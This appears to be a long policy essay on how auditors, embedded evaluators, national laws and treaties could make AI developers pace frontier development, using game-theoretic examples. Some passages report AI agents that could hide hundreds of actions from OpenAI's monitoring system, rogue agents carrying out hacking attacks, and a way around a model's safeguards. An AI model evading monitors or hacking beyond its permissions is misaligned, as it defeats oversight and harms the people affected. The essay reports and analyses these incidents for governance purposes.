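Credit rating agencies faced a similar temptation before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The agencies also misjudged the housing market, so payment was not the only cause. Hadfield and Clark emphasise that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them. They give a similar warning about Boeing's 737 MAX.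 Two of these airliners crashed after the US aviation regulator had relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work. Government inspectors had repeatedly reported that oversight was inadequate.

A field experiment in India gives stronger evidence that auditors' pay matters. Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

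Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each one mattered. It also depended on measurements that a second team could repeat. Evaluators of an AI system often have no agreed way to measure whether it would turn against its developer. Even without one, a government could copy the experiment's random assignment and central fund for AI auditors, if there were enough qualified auditors.

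### Rewarding vigilance

The Gujarat researchers paid auditors for accuracy rather than for finding violations. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows why this distinction could matter for AI by comparing two ways for a government to reward private regulators. A bounty pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies, while a "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

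In the model, a regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection, which lowers its profit by 1. In the main example, investing raises its chance of catching an unsafe company from zero to 60%. Companies see whether the regulator has invested before they decide how to behave. The table gives the regulator's profit when the government's payment is 1.2.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant incentive, regulator invests | Vigilant incentive, regulator doesn't invest |
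|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, the regulator does better in every row by not investing. A larger bounty would make investment profitable while companies were unsafe. But once companies started behaving safely, the regulator would have nobody to catch and would stop investing, and the companies could become unsafe again.

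The vigilant incentive works when companies adjust to their regulator, because the regulator then earns 0.2 by investing and nothing otherwise. It works less well when companies are safe whatever the regulator does, since the regulator can save money by relaxing. When Bova and colleagues simulate 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy successful strategies, many but not all regulators invest when society needs them to.

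The government can take its money back only if it discovers what the regulator missed, and the model assumes that it always does. If it discovers only some failures, it has to offer more. A payment of 1.2 is enough if the government discovers more than 83% of failures, but it must be above 4 if the government discovers only 25%. Bova and colleagues accept that their scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, but governments were hoping to buy that expertise from the regulators.

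Bova and colleagues also find that a government that regulates companies directly deters more unsafe behaviour at the same detection rate. But it slows companies down even when the danger is low and society would gain from speed. Private regulators tend to stop investing in those cases, which the paper treats as an advantage of the market. This advantage matters less when AI could do great harm to outsiders, because unnecessary caution then does little harm by comparison. The model matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose, so the results don't cover what happens when companies look for a lenient one.

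### Certificates and registers

California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a voluntary scheme similar to the regulatory market. The state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers. If somebody sued a certified developer over an injury or damaged property, the developer could use its certificate as a defence.

Such a certificate is worth most to developers that liability already deters. In the five-developer example, a developer that can pay 3,600 in damages loses 30 by racing. If a lax certifier approved it and the defence always succeeded, it would gain 6 instead. A developer with assets of only 500 gains 1 by racing without a certificate, so a strict certifier that required it to pace would not attract it. A lax one would raise its gain to 6. The bill's effect would have depended on how well the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

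Assembly Bill 1405, introduced the same year, proposed to have AI auditors enrol in a public register and to let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A register can help customers and officials identify bad auditors, but it does not change who chooses and pays auditors.

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei asks for legislation on risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. thezvi supports independent audits of companies' risk reports but doubts that a law could make the reports hard to manipulate. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's 2025 AI law and kept its own separate policy.

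### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI tried embedded evaluation before promising to adopt it. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the researchers had not verified this. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it.

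After their pledges in September, Anthropic and OpenAI argued with evaluators about who would control publication. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it sought only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

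Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi examines these agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The main published terms differ considerably between the two companies.

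| Evaluator | Work and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be removed, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
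| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings |

METR will also examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Faculty, which is owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An open letter from evaluators on minimum conditions, signed by more than 200 researchers, argues that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies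 they assess. Nonprofits that fund themselves avoid this conflict, but they still depend on the company for continued access.

Evaluators' dependence on companies for access can influence what they write. METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and stood by their findings, but they said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators in future had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. But evaluators do not always lose access when they criticize a company. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak survey about how people used the model. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access.

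### The complaint about access

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but says they do not give evaluators the employee-level access that Altman promised. The assessments are short, evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

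Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the three had broken its rules on sensitive company information. OpenAI disputed the researchers' account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Whatever their reason, the dismissals could make other employees more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

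OpenAI calls the November agreements a first phase and says it designed the rules to balance access with security and confidentiality. It also says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi finds this plausible because those commitments are weaker than what Altman promised. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the original pledge, though some information is still withheld.

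Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But a bank cannot choose its examiners, and they work for an agency that can punish it. The terms Anthropic and OpenAI have announced do not let any evaluator stop a training run or block a release.

Evaluators could still strengthen the threat that rivals will resume racing by telling them quickly when a developer breaks an agreement to pace development. Current assessments are designed mostly to study whether models are safe, not how fast a company is developing them, and thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments.

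### The nuclear operators' inspectors

American nuclear operators built a stronger system of private inspection after the Three Mile Island accident. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. INPO's teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years and rate it. INPO reveals the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, which embarrasses badly run companies in front of their peers.

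INPO avoids the main weakness of a regulatory market because operators cannot choose a more lenient inspector. It also benefits from having few members, since chief executives know one another and can see who is falling behind. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. That belief gave each operator a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

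Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's power to step in.

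Advanced AI has few enough developers for a similar body, at least within the United States. But an American body could not inspect Chinese developers without their consent, and those developers could move ahead quickly while its members limited their pace.

AI companies only partly share a reputation. A disaster at one could bring strict laws or public anger on all of them, so each has a reason to support inspections. But customers can switch companies, so a smaller accident at one company may help its rivals. Most nuclear operators in INPO's early years were regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by sharing their methods. AI companies already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and would probably worry more about inspectors on loan from those competitors. If the inspectors told a member company to slow down, they could also expose the whole group to an antitrust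 suit.

AI most clearly fails to meet the third condition, a regulator to back up the inspectors. A nuclear operator that ignored INPO could lose its federal licence to run a reactor, but an American company does not need a federal licence to train an AI model.

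## Enforcement by a national government

A national government could require a licence to train advanced AI, or fine any developer that races, whether or not the developer agreed to pace. In a voluntary pact, three of the five developers pace and two stay out because nobody can make them join. A law binds all five if they operate in the country. Each then ends at 0 instead of −10, so a developer can sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968).

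A developer gains 6 by racing. If the government detects racing with probability *q* and charges a fine *F*, a racer expects to pay *qF*, so racing is no longer profitable once *qF* is at least 6. If the chance of detection is 20%, the fine must be at least 30, and if it is 5%, at least 120. At 1%, the fine would have to be at least 600, which a developer with assets of 500 could not pay.

Enforcement also reassures developers that would pace if they trusted the others to do the same. In the stag hunt, a developer must be about 84% sure that each of its four rivals will pace before it does so itself. An expected fine of 6 for racing lowers this to about 67%, because racing becomes a less attractive way to play safe. If the expected fine is more than 10, pacing is better whatever the others do.

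### An inspector with its own interests

These figures are based on a fixed chance of detection. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily, because inspections cost it more than fines do. The political scientist George Tsebelis objected in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989) that inspectors respond to incentives too. If a higher fine makes everyone comply, inspectors find no violations and have less reason to inspect.

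Suppose an agency spends 2 to inspect a developer and values catching a racer at 8. An inspection always reveals racing, but only after the harm is done. If the agency expected the developer to race, it would inspect. A developer that expected an inspection would pace, the agency would then stop inspecting, and the developer would go back to racing. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random. The developer races 25% of the time, because an inspection is then worth 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the agency, which equals its cost. If the fine is *F*, the agency inspects with probability 6/*F*, which makes the expected fine equal to the developer's gain of 6 from racing.

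| Fine | Chance of inspection | Chance that a developer races |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 40% | 25% |
| 30 | 20% | 25% |
| 60 | 10% | 25% |

A higher fine therefore reduces inspections but leaves violations unchanged. On average, 1.25 of the five developers race and the public loses 25, which is much better than losing 100.

In this game, the amount of racing depends on the agency's costs and rewards. If an inspection costs 1 instead of 2, racing falls to 12.5%. This is an argument for keeping inspectors permanently inside AI companies, where each further check costs little. If an inspection still costs 2 but the agency may keep a fine of 30, catching a racer is worth 38 to it and racing falls to about 5%, though the agency then has a reason to invent violations.

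The result changes if the agency can commit itself to an inspection rate. If the fine is 30 and developers believe the agency's promise to inspect each of them 21% of the time, a racer expects to pay 6.3, so all five pace. The inspections cost 2.1 in total, compared with 2 when the agency made no commitment and a quarter of developers raced. A higher fine is useful again, because with a fine of 60 the agency needs to inspect each developer only slightly more than 10% of the time.

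A government may find it hard to keep its promise to inspect developers. Once every developer complies, inspectors find no violations, and an official looking for savings will want to cut inspections. A legislature can prevent this by writing the inspection schedule into law. The US Mine Act of 1977, for example, requires inspectors to visit every underground mine at least four times a year, however good its record.

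### Who pays for punishment

Each company that could punish a racer would rather leave it to the others, as with sanctions among peers, but people are often more willing to punish than this suggests. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money per round. Each unit put into a common project returned 0.4 to every member, so contributing benefited the group but lost the contributor money. In some rounds, students could also pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. The researchers reshuffled the groups after every round, so punishers could not profit from the better behaviour they encouraged.

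In the last round without punishment, 59% of the students contributed nothing. In the last round with punishment, 39% contributed everything they had and 78% contributed at least 15 units. About 84% of the students punished somebody at least once.

People may also come to prefer a group that punishes. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), 84 people chose before each of 30 rounds whether to join a group whose members could sanction one another or one without sanctions. In the first round, 37% chose the group with sanctions. By the last round 93% did, and they contributed nearly everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. Developers that resist a law might likewise come to support it after seeing it work. However, the participants could leave a group they disliked, whereas a company would have to move abroad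 to escape a national law.

Some people punish cooperators. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar experiment with 1,120 people in 16 cities. In cities where many participants punished people who had contributed more than themselves, punishment did little to increase cooperation. Average contributions ranged from 5.7 units out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment of cooperators was more common in societies with a weaker rule of law.

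Misdirected punishment weakens deterrence because a developer compares the fine it expects if it races with the fine it expects if it paces. Suppose the government fines 20% of developers that race and, by mistake or out of malice, 10% of those that pace. With a fine of 30, racing raises the expected penalty by only 3, so developers still race. The fine would have to be 60 to deter racing, and developers that pace would then pay an average of 6 despite doing nothing wrong.

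A government can pay inspectors out of taxes, so no company has to volunteer to enforce the rules, and courts can overturn mistaken fines. Profit-seeking companies may also lack the anger that Fehr and Gächter thought drove the students in their experiment to punish free riders, so paid enforcers may matter more in AI than in a laboratory game.

### Amodei's five principles

In June 2026, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. It would have the power to block the release of a dangerous model. His November essay goes further and covers training and use inside the company, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

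1. Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's.
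4. A much more capable new model could not help build later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and it has the most effect when AI research is moving fastest. If AI could build its successor in 30 days, a company could go through about 12 generations a year without a wait, but only about three with a 90-day wait before each new model could start work. If building a model took 300 days, the same wait would lengthen each cycle by at most 30%, and by less if staff and older models kept working in the meantime.

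Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast". He said that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable".

thezvi asks what would give the rules on reports and tests any force. Leading companies already test their models and bring in outsiders. A law that only required them to continue would change little, so most of the deterrent in Amodei's plan comes from the power to stop a training run or a release.

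### The proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would watch for dangerous capabilities and supervise their removal, along with the destruction of any superintelligence. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The newspaper considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of AI companies endorsed it.

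The sponsors have had trouble defining what they want to ban. Their one-page summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes the ban as covering AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover systems capable of disempowering humanity, but there is no agreed test for that.

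Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. For a developer with assets of 500, the risk of losing everything would outweigh the gain from racing even if the chance of punishment were only 1.2%. But officials may hesitate to destroy a company that employs thousands of people and supplies much of the economy. If they did so in only one in 20 proven cases, the expected penalty for a developer caught racing would be 25, less than a fine of 30 that they always collected. The people who make the decisions would also risk prison, which their company could not pay to avoid.

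Amodei and the sponsors disagree about whether advanced AI can be made safe. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. He also thinks a pause would give up great benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Casar replied to his essay that slowing down would not be enough, and that the law must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

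### What European law can compel

The European Union's AI Act already gives officials some of these powers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission says it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what companies report.

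If a violation has a 20% chance of being detected, a fine of 3% of turnover deters it only if the company would gain less than 0.6% of its turnover from it. A company in a close race might easily gain more. Losing the right to sell a model in Europe would usually be a much greater threat than the fine.

The AI Office first used these powers in late August. It sent formal requests for information to providers, including developers of some of the most advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer and can carry out its own evaluation if the answers are inadequate. The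 first requests came only three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These are early steps in an investigation, and requests for information do not slow training runs.

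### What American law can compel

The AI laws passed by American states are mostly transparency laws like California's. New York and Illinois have similar laws. Anthropic supported all three, but none limits how fast anyone may develop AI. States can also sue under older, broader laws. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he accused the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleging that it used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

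Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. Giving up profits is a weak deterrent by itself. In the example, a racer that loses its gain of 10 when caught still does better by racing unless the chance of being caught is at least 60%. The court order could matter more, since a judge can punish a company that disobeys it.

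Florida's attorney general has applied for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. This request is closer to a compulsory pause.

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw its models. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. The Indian Express'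 *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first major use of export law against AI models instead of chips. OpenAI also delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The order shows that Washington can act within days, without a new law. But export controls govern who may use a model, and this order did not stop Anthropic from training the next one. It also came without a clear standard. According to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic said the government gave it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that this revealed minor software flaws that other public models could find too. Such orders give companies no reason to be more careful if careful companies are as likely to receive them as careless ones.

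Three months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against using its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, said he didn't like the government "picking the customers" through its vetting. Amodei's June proposal would allow the government to block models only over four named dangers and would add protections against political favouritism. Such limits would make punishment slower but more predictable.

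### Regulatory capture

A regulator may also serve the companies it regulates. In the example, the public's loss of 100 is spread over millions of people, few of whom will follow the details of a technical rule. But each of the five developers has enough at stake to hire lobbyists. Sacks accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear as early as 2025, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

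Fixed costs can favour large companies even if officials are honest. Suppose audits and reports cost every company $2 million a year. A developer that earns $50 million would hardly notice, but a newcomer that earns $1 million would close. Privacy law provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the EU's data protection regulation took effect. The websites tended to drop small suppliers, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

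Amodei would exempt companies that are not at the frontier, which protects most start-ups but leaves a large cost for any company about to catch up. If safety costs hold back a newcomer, there is less competition, but there may also be one fewer developer in the race. The rule is harder to defend if the cost comes from paperwork that does not improve safety.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the current debate over AI looks like regulatory capture, according to UA.News. He argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas this debate is public and voters are wary of the industry. His argument is stronger for a law that Congress debates openly than for the technical thresholds an agency would set afterwards.

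Capture can also make rules too weak. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of Amodei's essay, says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. By his account, it would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Its text leaked, and a senior Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it. In his November essay, Amodei instead asks for a federal minimum that state laws may exceed. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

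The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but also thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks who would pay AI evaluators enough to compete with Anthropic, where entry-level staff earn around $400,000. Lower-paid evaluators might hope to be hired by the company they are judging. Government inspectors would face the same temptation, so it would be worth paying them more and requiring them to wait before joining a regulated company.

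### Slow rules and short terms of office

Congress can take several years to pass a law, and AI may change greatly in that time. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years. Amodei uses this problem to explain why Anthropic at first asked only for transparency. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules, but he also thought that even the newest policies were at least a year behind.

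Lawmakers can avoid some of the delay by leaving the thresholds to an agency, as Amodei proposes, but the agency still needs something to measure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, and that companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". OpenAI has suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. A fixed waiting period depends less on such measurements because it gives people time to study a model without first having to prove that it is dangerous.

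Officials may also care too little about harm that occurs after they leave office. Suppose the benefits of catching a racer are spread evenly over ten years, and the head of the agency in the inspection game expects to serve for two. The official counts only a fifth of the benefit, or 1.6 instead of 8. An inspection costs 2, so the agency never inspects and all five developers race, however large the fine. Long fixed terms and inspections required by statute both reduce this problem.

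A visible accident can mean that officials are rewarded sooner for acting. After the Hugging Face attack, attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress asking for immediate regulation of large AI models, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). But a government that waits for accidents will act too late if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

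### Governments that want to win

A government may not want its developers to pace. Each decision to race in the example leaves society 30 worse off, so a government will let its developers race if it sees a strategic gain of more than 30 in each racer. If half of the public's share of the harm falls on other countries and the government ignores that half, a gain of more than 20 is enough. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown with the words "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In 2025 he had signed an order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws.

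The same administration took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use, so a government that wants to win the AI race may still enforce rules against dangers it recognises. It will probably care most about foreign spies and hackers, and less about how fast its own companies develop AI.

US states can act when the federal government does not, though they have economic interests too. California sued OpenAI even though the AI boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The federal government also has another reason to hold back from enforcing the law, because it fears that foreign developers would take the lead.

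## Agreements between states

A national law can bind every developer in one country, but the same problem remains between countries. Suppose five states replace the five developers, with the same payoffs. Each gains 6 by letting its companies race, and no higher authority can fine those that do. In *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) point out that without such an authority, taxes and quotas are almost impossible to apply to a global problem. A treaty between states therefore has to be self-enforcing.

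Economists call a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The pact in which three of five developers pace is an example. According to Grabisch and colleagues, Barrett and others found in the 1990s that a climate treaty without extra incentives typically attracts only two or three countries. Later work on a common version of the model puts the limit at four, however many countries there are. As *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains, a coalition makes a greater effort when a country joins and a smaller one when a country leaves, which rewards joining to some extent. But most countries still do better by free riding.

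A coalition of three countries could do more about AI than about the climate, because most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, while nearly every country emits greenhouse gases. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

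A treaty can also make leaving expensive. Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost can lead to a larger stable coalition. In the five-state example, a member of a full pact gains 6 by leaving, so an exit cost above 6 would keep all five states in. But it would give a state that had never joined no reason to join, and somebody would have to collect the money. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and later left it.

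### What a treaty has to do

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make its members comply, and require them to cut emissions substantially. In his view, the Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States did not ratify it, and Canada, which did, had emissions 30% above its target in 2005. An earlier climate convention had almost full participation and perfect compliance, but it didn't require anyone to cut emissions.

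The three aims can conflict. After the United States stayed out of Kyoto, Canada and Japan worried that their industries would lose business to countries without emissions limits. Before they would ratify, both countries demanded generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb. Granting this credit increased participation but weakened the treaty.

Conditional promises, like those AI companies have made, did little to help in climate negotiations. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and the Europeans dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, the Europeans offered to cut emissions by 15% on similar terms. The other countries refused again, and the Europeans settled for a cut of 8%.

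Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on steel, and the WTO ruled against them. WTO rules allowed the European Union to retaliate, and the EU targeted products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due to begin. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because other members could then have denied it their low tariffs.

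### Making outsiders want to join

The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* explains that the Montreal Protocol bans members from trading chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, with non-members. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until the rest had almost no choice but to join. Rich members also helped pay poorer members' costs and shared technology with them. India, which planned to produce more CFCs, at first resisted joining.

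The boycott that turned the five-developer dilemma into a stag hunt has a similar tipping point. If each boycotting state withholds trade worth 2.5, a state that races while two others pace loses 5 in trade but gains 6 from racing, so it still comes out ahead. If three others pace, it loses 7.5 and does better to join them. A treaty could therefore require four signatures before taking effect, because each signatory would then have three partners and a reason to stay.

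According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus has suggested a similar club for the climate, whose members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders could not get. Barrett distinguishes such penalties from border taxes on the emissions from making a product. A border tax stops outsiders from gaining a competitive advantage, but they can still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts. A broad trade restriction can deter this free riding without requiring officials to work out how each product was made.

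However, Barrett warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. An embargo usually also hurts the countries that impose it. If refusing to trade lowers each member's payoff by 1 and the outsider races anyway, every member would do better to resume trade. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) reports numerical simulations with two groups of countries. The threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement in some cases but was unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in others.

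### What an AI treaty could offer or withhold

Advanced chips are probably AI's closest equivalent to CFCs. Only a few companies can make them, and frontier development requires thousands of them. Treaty members could sell them only to one another, and could also restrict access to their markets, data centres or best models. Scher and colleagues propose offering members security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions if these incentives are not enough.

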